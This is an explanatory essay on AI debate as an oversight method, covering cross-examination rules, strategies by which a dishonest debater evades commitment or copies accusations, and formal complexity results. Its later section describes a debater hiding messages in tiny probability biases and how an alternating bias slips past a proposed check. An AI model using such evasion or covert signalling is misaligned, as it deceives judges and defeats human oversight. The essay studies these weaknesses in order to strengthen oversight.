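The debaters may write as many notes as they like about what they mean, and the judge never sees them. Notes protect an honest debater. If B writes in round 2 that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10, B's partner can read the note and give the same definition. A debater who wants to avoid committing to a definition would not write the note, and its partner would then have to guess what it meant.

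Barnes and colleagues expected A's partner to have a "significant statistical edge" against a debater who changed its meaning. They gave no figures, but a simple case suggests how large the edge might be. Suppose "the iceberg" has two possible meanings, B always gives the one that is convenient now, and B's partner picks one at random. Half the time the answers differ, and A's partner can correctly attribute the less convenient one to B's partner. When the answers match, A's partner has to guess. Overall, A's partner is right 75% of the time. If B's partner gave the less convenient meaning 90% of the time, A's partner would be right 95% of the time.

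### Why a losing team would challenge

The rules don't specify what happens after a wrong guess or if the two answers are the same, or how many challenges a team may make. One reader asked about all three and objected that a losing team can gamble on a blind guess.

Suppose a dishonest team has a 10% chance of winning, and a wrong guess loses the debate. Challenging an honest answer raises the dishonest team's chance to 50%, however consistent the honest team has been. If there were no penalty for guessing wrong, its chance would be 55%, because it could continue the debate after a wrong guess.

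The test helps the honest team much less. If the team has a 90% chance of winning, it should risk a challenge only when its partner's guess is more than 90% likely to be right. If the guess is right 75% of the time, the team shouldn't challenge, even though B really is changing its meaning.

The rules could cancel a challenge when the two answers are the same. This would protect honest partners only when they use identical words, which people rarely do. A's partner has also read everything B wrote in the debate, so they might recognise B's style and pick the other answer without finding any difference in meaning.

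Cancelling the challenge would still leave what the critic called information leakage. A's partner reads the whole debate during a challenge, while B's partner reads only the early part. Suppose A has been vague about "the iceberg" and fears a question about it. A can challenge an unrelated answer so that its partner learns which step B is attacking. If B later asks that partner what A meant, the partner knows which meaning to give. A could therefore benefit even from a challenge that fails. If the rules allow only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team might use it early just to stop the honest team from using it.

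These leaks matter less for AI systems. An operator can discard a copy of the system after it answers and make a fresh one for the next question, but a person can't forget a debate after reading it.

Another reader pointed out that B's partner might match B's answer by predicting how the debate had gone. A partner who reads the vague claim about the iceberg in round 2 could guess that A would attack the step from displacement to spilling, and so choose the meaning that defends that step. A good guess helps here because A has already attacked by the time B's partner answers. Guessing helps a snapshot copy less under the 2019 rules, because the honest debater can hear the copy's answer first and then attack whichever step that answer makes false.

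This reader wanted B to answer directly, without anyone going back to an earlier point. A would ask as soon as it suspected B of hiding behind an ambiguity, and might then have to drop its current line of questioning and start again on the other one. The reader thought this would be safer but would take longer. It would work only if A noticed the ambiguity early, because B would know everything that had happened before the question.

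### Comparing the answers directly

A third reader agreed that the 50% chance was "a fatal flaw" and wanted a baseless challenge to have almost no chance of success. This reader proposed that A ask a yes-or-no question and name the earlier round it concerns. B answers it, and B's partner answers it from B's notes up to that round. If the answers differ, A wins the debate outright.

A baseless challenge should now nearly always fail against honest partners with clear notes. Nobody has to guess who wrote which answer, so style reveals nothing. A's partner also stays outside and learns nothing about the debate, so B can challenge A later. The proposer noted that any version of the test could achieve this with larger teams.

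The critic expected yes-or-no answers to catch less trickery because they remove the need for a judgement that the original test allowed. In that test, A's partner could decide whether two answers differed in a way that mattered. For example, "dog" and "canine" should usually count as the same answer, but a debate might depend on the difference between them.

### Saying yes to everything

The critic then found what looked like a larger flaw. B and B's partner can agree beforehand to answer yes to every question, so they will never disagree, even if the notes are blank. For example, both would say yes when asked whether "the iceberg" means only the ice, and also when asked whether it means the ice and the air.

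The proposer replied that A also uses the answers in its argument. If A expects B to say yes, it can choose a question where a yes damages B's case. For example, it can ask whether "the iceberg" means only the ice, then attack the step from displacement to spilling. It can also show the judge that B said yes to two incompatible definitions. The proposer still admitted that "there is something weird here".

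The reply seems right if the judge sees B's answers and holds B to them, because a debater who says yes to everything will also say yes to "Is your conclusion false?" But if A can benefit from a question only when the partners' answers differ, B can say yes to every question without risk.

B could also use the strategy selectively, by writing honest notes about most of its argument and telling its partner to say yes whenever the notes leave a question open. Its answers would then look normal until A asked about the one phrase B had left vague. The judge might still catch B agreeing to both meanings of that phrase, but A would have to find the phrase first.

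### Negating questions at random

The critic suggested fixing this with random negation, which means randomly choosing whether to ask a question in its plain or negated form. One partner might be asked "Does B think the animal is a dog?" and the other "Does B think the animal is not a dog?" If both say yes, their answers conflict.

The critic didn't specify how to choose the forms or work out the odds, so the calculations below are not the critic's. Suppose first that the partners always get opposite forms of the question, assigned at random. B can always say yes while its partner always says no. If B gets the plain question, B has said that the animal is a dog, and its partner has denied that it is not a dog. If B gets the negated question, both have said that it is not a dog. Their answers always match, even though neither has thought about the animal.

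Flipping a separate coin for each partner closes this gap. The partners then get the same form half the time and opposite forms the other half. If both always say yes, their answers conflict when the forms differ, and if one always says yes and the other always says no, their answers conflict when the forms are the same. Either way, each question has a 1 in 2 chance of producing a conflict. Agreeing in advance on a longer list of answers doesn't help, because the partners can't know which form each will get. Their chance of matching on all ten questions is 1 in 1,024.

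Honest partners will sometimes fail the same test. Suppose each misreads 5% of questions, independently of the other. Their answers conflict when exactly one makes a mistake, which happens on 9.5% of questions (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Over ten questions, they have a 63% chance of at least one conflict, so if a single conflict loses the debate, an opponent can usually beat them by asking enough questions.

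A more lenient rule would allow a few conflicts:

| Questions asked | Conflicts needed to lose | Honest partners who lose | Partners with fixed answers who escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 1% | 17% |
| 20 | 6 | 0.9% | 2% |
| 30 | 8 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

With 30 questions the test separates honest partners from those who always give fixed answers quite well, though it would be tiring for people.

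A lenient rule does much worse against partners who are evasive only about the ambiguous phrase. Suppose they answer eight of ten questions as honest partners would and give fixed answers to the two about that phrase. They then have only about a 6% chance of reaching four conflicts. A could ask all ten questions about that phrase if it knew which phrase to ask about. But cross-examination was meant to make one contradiction about one phrase decisive, and a rule that forgives three conflicts in ten mostly defeats that purpose.

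The critic recognised that random negation also depends on the partners not using the negation itself to coordinate. Because the word "not" is easy to spot, the partners could agree to affirm the plain version of every question, saying yes to "Is it a dog?" and no to "Is it not a dog?" Their answers would always match. But A writes the plain version, so A can decide what they affirm. A can get them to agree first that "the iceberg" means only the ice, and then that it means the ice and the air. To avoid contradicting themselves, they would have to keep to one meaning, and A could then attack the step that is false under that meaning.

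B and its partner might try a rule that A can't guess. For example, they could say yes whenever a question has an even number of words. "Does B think the animal is a dog?" has eight words, so B says yes. Adding "not" makes nine, so B's partner says no, and the two answers agree. The partners have coordinated without choosing an animal. But "Does B think that the animal is a dog?" also has nine words, so they would have to say no, which contradicts B's first answer. A can expose this rule by asking the same question in slightly different words, as long as the judge sees the answers.

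A could make the negation harder to spot by choosing questions with natural opposites. "Does your interval include 5?" and "Does your interval leave out 5?" are equally simple, and neither looks like the negation of the other. The critic pointed out that if A asks only questions like these, it has fewer ways to make B commit. Many useful questions have no natural opposite. For example, "Did the iceberg not sink because the air escaped?" could mean that it didn't sink, or that it sank for some other reason.

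Negated questions may also confuse honest partners. Someone who answers yes to "Is the animal not a dog?" might mean that it is a dog or that it isn't. Suppose honest partners misread 15% of negated questions and 5% of plain ones. Their chance of losing under the rule of four conflicts in ten then rises from 1% to about 9%. Asking them to mark a statement as true or false would remove some of this confusion, since "false" in reply to "The animal is not a dog" has only one meaning.

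### Questions that make honest partners disagree

The proposer had already noticed that A could also win by asking an obscure, irrelevant question, like the one about the falling tree, because honest partners might well give different answers to it.

If B's notes don't cover the question and neither partner has a view, each might as well guess at random. Their answers will conflict half the time, and when they do, A will win the debate outright. A baseless challenge is then at least as likely to succeed as it was in the original test. If A can ask ten such questions without penalty, the honest team will almost certainly lose.

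Honest partners could protect themselves by agreeing to say no whenever they are unsure. But if questions are randomly negated, two partners who both say no to opposite forms of a question contradict each other. To avoid this, they would have to recognise the negation and apply their default to the plain version. A negation that is hard to spot therefore hinders partners who always say yes, but it also makes honest partners more likely to contradict each other on obscure questions. Letting partners decline a question would help, but a dishonest team could then decline awkward questions, as it can in ordinary cross-examination when refusals are allowed.

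Much of the danger comes from letting any mismatch decide the debate automatically. In the version for AI systems, the questioner must show the judge the answer, and the judge can ignore a contradiction that is irrelevant to the debate.

Strict punishment does have one advantage, which is that it can give two dishonest debaters a reason to become slightly more honest. If debates often end when someone catches a lie, the debater who lies more blatantly will tend to lose first. The critic made this point in reply to the worry that such debaters would have no reason to improve.

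For example, suppose that one debater lies in 10% of its statements and the other in 20%, each makes one statement per round, and every lie is caught. Only the more dishonest debater lies in 18% of rounds, and only the less dishonest one in 8%. If one is caught before the other, it is the more dishonest one 69% of the time. Training would then favour lying less, even before either debater was fully honest.

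The critic added that this depends on how far judges reward "being a correct stickler on irrelevant points". Giving A an outright win for any mismatch rewards such behavior as much as possible. It would strengthen the incentive to lie less, but also encourage debaters to look for obscure questions instead of flaws in the argument.

### An answerer with no word in mind

The critic illustrated the limits of yes-or-no questions with a game in which one player thinks of a word and the other asks questions to narrow it down. The answerer can cheat by switching to another word that fits every answer so far whenever the guesser gets close. Or the answerer can skip choosing a word and always give the answer that leaves the most possibilities open. Either way, the answers never contradict each other, so the guesser has no proof of cheating.

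Suppose the possible words are *cat*, *cup*, *horse*, *lamp* and *sheep*, and B cheats using the second method. A asks whether the word is an animal. B says yes, because three of the five words are animals. A then asks whether it contains the letter *e*. B says yes again, because two of the three animals, *horse* and *sheep*, contain it.

Now A challenges B about the word it had at the start. If A asks whether that word was an animal, B's partner can apply the same method to the original five words and also say yes. The partners agree, though neither has a word in mind. Random negation makes no difference, because both partners understand the question and use the same list.

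A would do better to ask whether the starting word contained an *e*. B's partner would say no, because three of the original five words don't contain one. B said yes during the game, so it must now contradict either its partner or itself. One yes-or-no question can catch B, but only if A picks the right one.

Asking for the word itself is much simpler. If B names *horse*, its partner has to name *horse* too. A partner choosing at random from the original list has a one-in-five chance of matching, which would fall to one in 1,000 with 1,000 possible words. As the critic observed, B's only good strategy is to write a word in its notes, and B then has to stick to that word.

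Getting the same result with a yes-or-no question is hard. A could ask whether B's notes contain a word, but the notes might tell B's partner to pretend that they do. Under the original rules, the opposing debater can read the notes and would see this instruction, but the partners could keep it out of the notes by agreeing on the trick before the debate.

A yes can also leave out what A wants to know. A reader passed on an example from Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, in which someone asks whether they should eat whatever the debater thinks they should eat tonight. Garrabrant offered this as a way to get an open-ended answer from a yes-or-no debate. In cross-examination, a debater could say yes without having any food in mind, and A would have to ask which food it meant before A had anything to attack.

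One of the OpenAI researchers had a related doubt about using the question in a debate. Their rules define a question by what a snapshot of the questioner would say it meant. That snapshot wouldn't know whether the question was equivalent to "Should I eat potatoes tonight?", because that depends on what the debater believes.

Short open answers might avoid some of these problems. In the prime-counting debate, A could ask B and B's partner to list the primes they count between 5 and 10. One might write "7" and the other "5 and 7". These answers are as easy to compare as yes and no, and each gives A something definite to attack. This works well for numbers, but if the answers were phrases like "the iceberg's displacement", someone would again have to decide whether two different wordings mean the same thing.

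The better A can predict B's answers, the less it loses by asking only yes-or-no questions. Barnes and colleagues assumed that an AI debater knows how its opponent will answer, and formal protocols that ask for single bits of a computation rely on similar knowledge. A debater with that knowledge could work out that asking about the letter *e* would expose B. A human opponent who knows only what B has said would have to find that question by trial and error.

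## What do the formal results guarantee, and what do they assume?

Formal models of debate replace the judge with a simple computer program, called the verifier, and the argument with a computation made of small steps. Researchers can then prove which questions the honest debater wins no matter what its opponent does. The proofs support cross-examination, but they assume limits on what a debater can say that rule out most of the evasions the human debaters used.

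### From PSPACE to NEXP

Complexity theorists group questions by how much time or memory a computer needs to answer them. The judge in these models has polynomial time, so its work can grow like n² or n³ with the length n of the question, but not like 2ⁿ. NP contains the questions whose solutions such a judge can check when given one, as with a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially many steps. NEXP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long, too long for the judge to read. NEXP includes every question in PSPACE, and theorists expect it to be larger, though nobody has proved it.

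Irving and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE by watching two debaters who play perfectly. A judge who checks a solution from one side can settle only questions in NP.

The method applies the halving from the prime-counting debate to a program's memory. A program with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so it can run for about that many steps before it must repeat a state and loop. Debater A claims that the program ends with "yes" and states what the memory contains halfway through. Debater B picks the half that is wrong, and after 100 halvings the judge has a single step to check. A writes down 100 states of 100 bits each, or 10,000 bits, which is less than a page of text. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) relates this to the splitting used in Savitch's theorem, a 1970 result about what computers can do with limited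 memory.

Debate in this form cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues explained that one could work out who wins by trying every possible debate in turn and reusing the same memory each time, which takes only as much memory as the transcript is long. The judge has to read the transcript, so its length is polynomial, and so is the memory needed.

### A computation too big to write down

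Halving fails if a single state of the program is too long for the judge to read. For example, a program might update a spreadsheet of a billion cells about a trillion times. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and each update changes one cell according to a fixed rule about a few others. A can't write out the whole sheet as it stands halfway through, so it has to describe the sheet loosely, and many different sheets will fit that description.

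Barnes and colleagues found this manageable in the first round, when only the middle sheet is vague. In their example, one middle sheet follows from the start and a different one leads to A's false ending. These differ in at least one cell, so B can ask about that cell to learn which half to challenge. In later rounds, the descriptions at both ends of the disputed stretch are vague too. Exponentially many middle sheets may fit the beginning and exponentially many the end, even though no sheet fits both. B could ask about cell after cell without learning which half contains the error.

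With cross-examination, B can ask a copy of A saved at the start of the debate what a given cell contains after a given update. Suppose, for every cell and every update, such copies give one of the two answers more than half the time. These majority answers form a complete history of the spreadsheet. If the history starts correctly and ends with a false result, at least one update in it breaks the rules.

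B knows the usual answers because it is a copy of the same model, so it can play as if A had written the whole history down. Halving the history about 40 times leads B to an update that breaks the rules, and A must then say what is in the few cells involved. If A gives the usual answers, the judge can see the mistake. If A changes one of them, B asks fresh copies about that cell until one gives the usual answer, then shows the judge the contradiction.

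Barnes and colleagues gave this argument for their claim that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. They referred to a separate proof and wrote out only the case where every bit has a usual answer. That case covers nearly everything if a copy must reply 0 or 1, because one of the two answers must come up at least half the time. An exact tie doesn't help A either, since B can soon collect both answers. But if copies can refuse 90% of the time, the usual answer to every question is a refusal, and B has no history to search. The argument doesn't cover the evasive debater from the 2019 experiments.

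The history can also include a solution chosen by A, which can be exponentially long. This extends the argument from long computations to NEXP, where a "yes" depends on a proof that someone has to supply.

Classical proof systems have a similar gap between questioning one prover and questioning several. A weak judge questioning a single powerful prover can check any claim in PSPACE. If the judge can question two or more provers who cannot communicate, it can check any claim in NEXP, because no prover can fit its answers to what the others were asked. In debate, the isolated provers are copies of one debater and the opponent chooses the questions, whereas the classical judge has to choose its own, usually at random, because every prover is trying to convince it.

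Those classical methods also need a precise definition of the task. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the main theorem about a single prover becomes false if steps of the computation can consult a black box, which is how they model human judgement. They avoid this problem by using competing provers.

### Debaters with limited time

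The PSPACE and NEXP results assume that debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest debater might have to follow a trillion updates, or 2ⁿ, to find one error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues looked for protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with no time limit. They call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the computation needed by the honest debater as well as the judge.

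Suppose a model drafts a contract of 1,000 clauses and claims that no two of them conflict. There are 499,500 pairs to compare, and each comparison needs a human judgement. In the simplest protocol, debater A writes down its finding for every pair. Debater B names one pair where it says A is wrong, and the judge compares only those two clauses. If A's record is correct, A wins whichever pair B names. If the record contains an error, B can find it by making the same comparisons, and A loses.

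For a computation of T steps, each debater does work roughly proportional to T log T. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. The judge's reading time is proportional to *l* log T, where *l* is the length of the text behind one judgement. Under the halving protocol, reading time would be proportional to S log T, where S is the size of the program's memory. If T is a million, S is 100,000 bits and *l* is 1,000 bits, reading time falls from about two million units to 20,000, ignoring constant factors.

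Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination as a debate in which either debater or the judge can question independent copies of the debaters that cannot communicate. They add that the judge may read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it.

The contract protocol uses only the second half of that definition. Nobody questions a copy of A, and A is bound by its answers because it writes them all down before B chooses which ones to check. Barnes had rejected this kind of advance commitment for arguments in natural language, but it works here because the instructions specify beforehand which steps A must complete, and A has time to complete them.

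The same protocol works when A has to come up with the solution itself. A proposes a plan and writes out an argument that it will succeed, and B names a faulty step in the argument. The result covers any plan that people could have checked by going through the whole argument carefully, but not a plan that is correct for reasons no human-readable argument of reasonable length could set out.

### When people give different answers

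People shown the same contract clauses may disagree, and one person may answer differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also studied a stochastic oracle, a stand-in for human judgement that answers "yes" with some probability each time. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Reviewers must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, but they won't always agree on which flaws are clear.

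At each step, A states the probability that a person would say "yes". Suppose it says there is a 75% chance that a person would call the flaw in one study clear. The debaters then draw a random number between 0 and 1 and record "yes" if the number is at most 0.75. The debate continues as if one person had given that answer.

Neither debater can be trusted to draw the number alone, so each asks an isolated copy of the other for one. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33, which counts as "yes". The result is random as long as one of the numbers is random and the other doesn't depend on it.

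The copies only supply these numbers in the protocol. No debater asks a copy what a phrase meant or whether it stands by a claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of their theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. That version doesn't need the copies because its random numbers come from outside the debate.

B can abort the debate at any step if it thinks A's probability is wrong. The judge then asks for many human judgements on that step and compares the share of "yes" answers with A's probability. A loses if the two differ by at least 1/(4*d), and B loses otherwise. If B never aborts, the last recorded answer decides the debate. A can't protect itself by hedging, because a report of 50% is wrong when 75% of people would say "yes".

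The number *d* is 150 times K, where K measures how sensitive the final result is to small errors in the individual probabilities. If every probability is off by at most one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than K percentage points. The honest debater is guaranteed to win at least 60% of debates. The majority result of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

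The judge's work no longer depends on the length of the computation, but it depends heavily on K. The formulas give these figures for three simple plans:

| Plan | K | Error that loses A a dispute (percentage points) | Human judgements to settle one dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement decides the result | 1 | 0.17 | 20 million |
| A majority of 101 judgements decides | about 8 | 0.02 | 1.3 billion |
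| All of 100 judgements must be "yes" | about 100 | 0.002 | 200 billion |

A person could carry out any of these plans with at most 101 judgements, so debate would save none. The protocol saves judgements only for computations with far more steps than K², and even when K is 1, the computation needs around 20 million steps. Much of this threshold comes from large constants in the proof. If *d* were 10 times K instead of 150 times, a dispute with K at 1 would take about 88,000 judgements, but the honest debater would be guaranteed to win only slightly more than half the time.

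The debaters need even more precise knowledge of human judgement than the judge does, because they have to be right at every step. With K at 1 and a million steps, the honest debater's estimate for each step must be as good as one based on 80 million human answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the debater to predict these answers from its training instead of asking people, but they acknowledge that this may overestimate the debaters' ability.

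### How much of a debate the judge must read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that, for everything efficient debate can decide, the judge can look at just a number of bits of the debate proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Strictly, the result covers PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra advice for each question length.

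The formal results start from an ordinary debate in which the judge would read the whole transcript and then apply a fixed procedure to reach a verdict. Any such procedure can run on a network of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. At the end of the debate, debater A writes down what every gate in the judge's procedure would output. Debater B then names one gate where A's output doesn't follow from the inputs. If A has written that an AND gate outputs 1 when one of its inputs is 0, the judge can see the mistake by reading only that gate's two inputs and its output.

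With *m* gates, the judge reads log₂ *m* bits to learn which gate B means, and three more to check it. The paper's figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input is the logarithm of the input length alone. For a procedure with a trillion gates, the theorem's bound is 43 bits.

If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must be able to read at least log₂ *n* bits. A judge who reads *q* bits, choosing each according to what it has read so far, can reach at most 2*^q^* different places in the input and transcript, so with a smaller *q* some input bits would be out of reach. Letting the judge choose at random saves no more than about three bits if it must still be right two-thirds of the time.

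Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this method cross-examination, although it involves no isolated copies and no questions. Both debaters see everything, and the power of debate stays at PSPACE with advice instead of rising to NEXP. The debaters have unlimited computing power, as they did in the 2018 model. The researchers leave open whether the count stays low when debaters have limited time, or in debates between real language models. A bit of a circuit is also much simpler than a sentence of an argument, so 43 bits may not correspond to 43 questions that a person could easily answer.

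### What the proofs leave out

All these models assume that the question has a defined answer. The program outputs 1 or 0, or it outputs 1 with a probability either above two-thirds or below one-third. "Are viruses alive?" has no such answer until someone writes rules for reaching one. The stochastic version could accept the question as a single step, and if half of all people say "yes", the correct report is 50%. This gives the debaters a correct answer to argue for, but only by treating the question as one about how people would answer.

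The formal models also let the judge reject a reply that has the wrong form. In the halving protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge checks that each state A gives is a possible state of the program. A debater who leaves a step blank, or writes that the step is badly framed, fails this check and loses. *Debate is efficient with your time* states that a debater's messages can be any strings, and that only the judge's procedure gives them meaning. The human judges in 2019 had no such procedure, so they had to decide whether "What do you mean by the density varying?" was a fair question or a way of stalling.

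The length of a formal debate is also fixed, so a debater can't delay the result or win by taking control of the conversation. The proofs therefore show what cross-examination can do once the rules have made evasion impossible, not that it defeats evasion in ordinary language.

An argument can rely on an ambiguous word even when both debaters follow the rules. Suppose the iceberg argument is two lines of a transcript. The first claims that the iceberg's displacement increases, and the second that the water therefore spills over. If 80% of people accept each line, A can truthfully report 80% for each. B knows that "displacement" changes meaning between the lines, but it can't win a dispute about either one because A has correctly predicted what people would say.

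The theorem guarantees the result people would reach by checking every line, and in this case they make the mistake too. The instructions could include a separate step for checking whether each term keeps its meaning from one line to the next, and B could then dispute A's report on that step. But someone would have to think of including the step, and people would have to do the check well.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge errors of this kind as a gap. Their oracle can be inconsistent, but the protocol treats its probabilities as correct, so a judgement that most people get wrong counts as right. They ask whether debate could still work if the oracle gave wrong answers to a limited set of questions, or to questions picked at random. The random case is more optimistic, because a dishonest debater would look for the questions that people get wrong.

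Limiting the debaters' time also narrows the guarantee. In these protocols, the honest debater can always find the error because the whole computation is short enough for it to repeat. The guarantee doesn't cover arguments whose flaws no debater can find. A later protocol, called prover-estimator debate, is designed to handle those.

### Biases too small to challenge

A debater can also follow the rules, answer every question well enough to survive a challenge and still use its answers for another purpose. In a September 2026 preprint, Holland and colleagues showed this for the stochastic protocol. Their debater's goals are to win and to make the transcript convey information about something the judge never asked. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, it might choose evidence that suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. The verdict that the bridge is unsafe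 can still be correct.

The attack uses the small errors that the protocol must tolerate. Both debaters estimate each probability from a limited number of samples, so even two honest debaters' estimates will differ slightly. B therefore aborts only when A's report is at least 1/(2*d*) away from B's own estimate. A can add a small bias Δ to every report if the hidden fact is true, and subtract it if the fact is false.

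Holland and colleagues proved that when biases are below 1/(16*d*), A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation gives "yes". With K at 1, the limit on bias is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that limit, A would report 50.04% or 49.96% when the true figure is 50%.

A reader learns almost nothing from one such report, but the recorded answers will contain slightly more or fewer "yes" entries than they should. The information they carry about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the reader knows it. Suppose every true probability is 50% and A's bias is just below the limit. Someone who counted the "yes" entries could then guess the hidden fact correctly about 60% of the time after 100,000 steps, 80% after a million and 98% after 5.8 million.

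That reader would need to know the true probabilities, which a judge who relies on debate usually doesn't. Holland and colleagues measure the information available in the transcript, whether or not anyone notices it. A second model that knew the probabilities could read the signal more easily than a person. The risk of hidden messages between AI systems is therefore clearer than the risk of a debater using the signal to sway the judge.

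The attack changes what the transcript conveys but has almost no effect on whether the verdict is correct. Cross-examination can't detect it, because A never refuses a question or changes its answers, and a copy of A with the same hidden aim would add the same bias if B asked it for a probability.

Holland and colleagues proposed giving B a second kind of challenge, for when A's reports lean the same way over many steps. The judge estimates the true probabilities for the last W steps, adds up A's errors with their signs, and rules against A if the total is too large. Sampling errors go in both directions and partly cancel, while a steady bias keeps adding up. The check catches biases of at least 1/(*d*√W), and a debater who keeps up such a bias wins at most one debate in 150. An unbiased debater with a correct answer still wins at least 60% of debates.

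The new limit is below 1/(16*d*) only if W is greater than 256. With a shorter window, the theorem doesn't cover the biases that got past the original protocol. The judge must also collect fresh judgements for every step in the window. With K at 1 and W at 256, that takes about 11 billion judgements, more than 500 times as many as an ordinary dispute. If the window covered the whole debate, a steady bias could convey almost nothing, but the judge would have to check every step, which debate is supposed to avoid.

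The check adds up signed errors, so it also misses a bias that changes direction. A could add Δ on odd-numbered steps and subtract it on even-numbered ones to signal that the hidden fact is true, and do the reverse to signal that it is false. The errors would cancel within the window, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the message. Holland and colleagues claim only that their check limits the steady bias they studied, not that it keeps a transcript free of hidden information.

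## What if the debater copies whatever its questioner does?

A debater that doesn't want to answer a question can ask one back. It can also repeat its opponent's accusation word for word, so that each side accuses the other of the same fault. Cross-examination deals fairly well with returned questions, but repeated accusations are harder because the judge may have no way to tell which one is true.

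### Answering a question with a question

In the 2019 debate about ice of uneven density, the dishonest debater asked for clarification and then added "Also, Q for you" and a question of its own. When everything happens in one conversation, answering that question moves the discussion to a topic the dishonest debater chose. If the honest debater insists on its own question instead, the judge sees that each debater has left a question unanswered, and both look equally unhelpful.

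Cross-examination moves the question outside that conversation. A snapshot copy can reply "Why do you give the same answer for both icebergs?", but only the questioner reads the reply. The honest debater doesn't have to respond, and the copy has no later turn to complain. The honest debater can even ask what the copy's question meant, since the rules of Barnes and colleagues allow questions about earlier cross-examination answers.

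The dishonest debater can still copy the tactic by cross-examining the honest debater. But quoting an exchange would use up one of its arguments, and it gains little if the honest debater's copies say what they meant.

A more stubborn debater could steer every round back to the same question. Barnes and Christiano deduct points each time a debater chooses where the debate goes next, and Barnes explained to Filan why this hurts the dishonest side more. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can lose points on several choices, then regain them by reaching the mistake and winning. A dishonest debater can make just as many choices, but its opponent's argument contains no mistake to find. For example, if a win is worth 100 points and each choice loses 2, an honest debater who needs ten choices to win gains 80 points overall, while a dishonest debater who copies those choices loses 20.

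### When the judge can't tell a move from its copy

The payments work because the honest debater knows where to look. Without that knowledge, copying is much more dangerous. Barnes and colleagues don't give a general argument for this, but one follows.

Suppose the rules give both debaters the same moves, and the dishonest debater can match every honest move with one that looks the same to the judge. The honest debater writes in the left column in half of all debates and in the right column in the other half. The judge sees the same kind of transcript either way, and so picks the left column with the same probability *f* in both cases. The honest debater then wins with probability *f* on the left and 1 − *f* on the right, which averages to one half. This is true for any *f*, so more careful instructions won't help unless they let the judge see a difference between the two sides.

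The honest debater therefore needs a move that the judge can distinguish from the opponent's copy of it. In the prime-counting debate, either side can say "you've miscounted" with equal confidence. But the judge can check the numbers from 6 to 10, see that only 7 is prime, and tell which debater's count is wrong.

To reach the 2019 target of 90% accuracy, at least 89% of debates would have to end at a claim judges can check. This assumes that judges are right about 95% of the claims they can check and guess when they can't check.

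The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a scoring system to make debaters concede honestly instead of inventing replies. A debater gains 1 point for seeming to defeat its opponent's last argument, loses 2 points when its own argument seems defeated, and scores 0 for conceding. In its example, one AI suggests spending $100 on a kitten. The second AI objects that the owner may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for the office instead. The first AI answers that a friend could take the kitten and that the owner's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. Each AI has now gained 1 point and lost 2.

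Honest debaters have good reason to stop there. But if every argument has a convincing reply, true or false, both sides lose points by continuing, and a debater does best to concede early even when it is right. After a discussion with a reader, the essay's author accepted that the judge could not then tell honest play from dishonest play. The author still hoped that convincing false replies would be harder to find during training than true ones. That would give honest debaters an advantage, but this is an assumption about people and models that the scoring system can't guarantee.

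### Why the 2019 team wanted symmetric rules

Symmetric rules make copying easier, but unequal rules can give the dishonest side an advantage. For instance, if attacking is easier than defending, a dishonest attacker benefits too. The 2019 team saw this with misleading accounts of a problem, which honest debaters handled better when they could present their own account.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised a related concern from policy debate, where building a case and refuting one are not equally easy. The team also worried about speaking order. In the 2018 digit-guessing game with four pixels, the honest player had done worse when it moved first.

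Because of these concerns, the structured format gives both sides the same tasks at the same time. Writing simultaneously also prevents a debater from copying its opponent within a round. It can still copy in the next round, though, and if both debaters are instances of the same model, one might predict what the other is about to write.

Barnes told Filan that debate first interested her because it seemed close to the best anyone could hope for. She saw little hope of supervising such systems at all if people didn't favour the truth even slightly when two evenly matched agents argued. Symmetric rules remove most other reasons for one side to win, but they can't create the slight preference for truth that she was counting on.

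### Two accusations about RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano showed how a dishonest debater can copy an honest objection that neither side can back up. Their example used RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find.

The question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a test that says it does, and then gives a proof that the test works. The proof has two steps:

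1. A certain lemma is true.
2. If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it says that a number has smaller factors.

The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no factors. It picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. No prime factor is smaller than X.
2. No prime factor is larger than X.

At least one of the dishonest debater's claims must be false, and the honest debater knows this from its own proof. But it doesn't know which one, because X was chosen to make them seem about equally likely. If it always knew which side of X to look on, it could find a factor of RSA-2048 by halving the range about a thousand times.

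Guessing doesn't help, because the chance of guessing correctly a thousand times in a row is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. After a wrong guess, the debate moves to a range that doesn't contain a factor, so the dishonest debater is then defending a true claim.

The honest debater can say only that one of its opponent's two steps must be wrong. The dishonest debater can say the same about the lemma and the step that follows from it, claiming to be sure that the proof contains a mistake but unable to say where. Only the honest debater's accusation is true, but the judge hears the same words from both sides.

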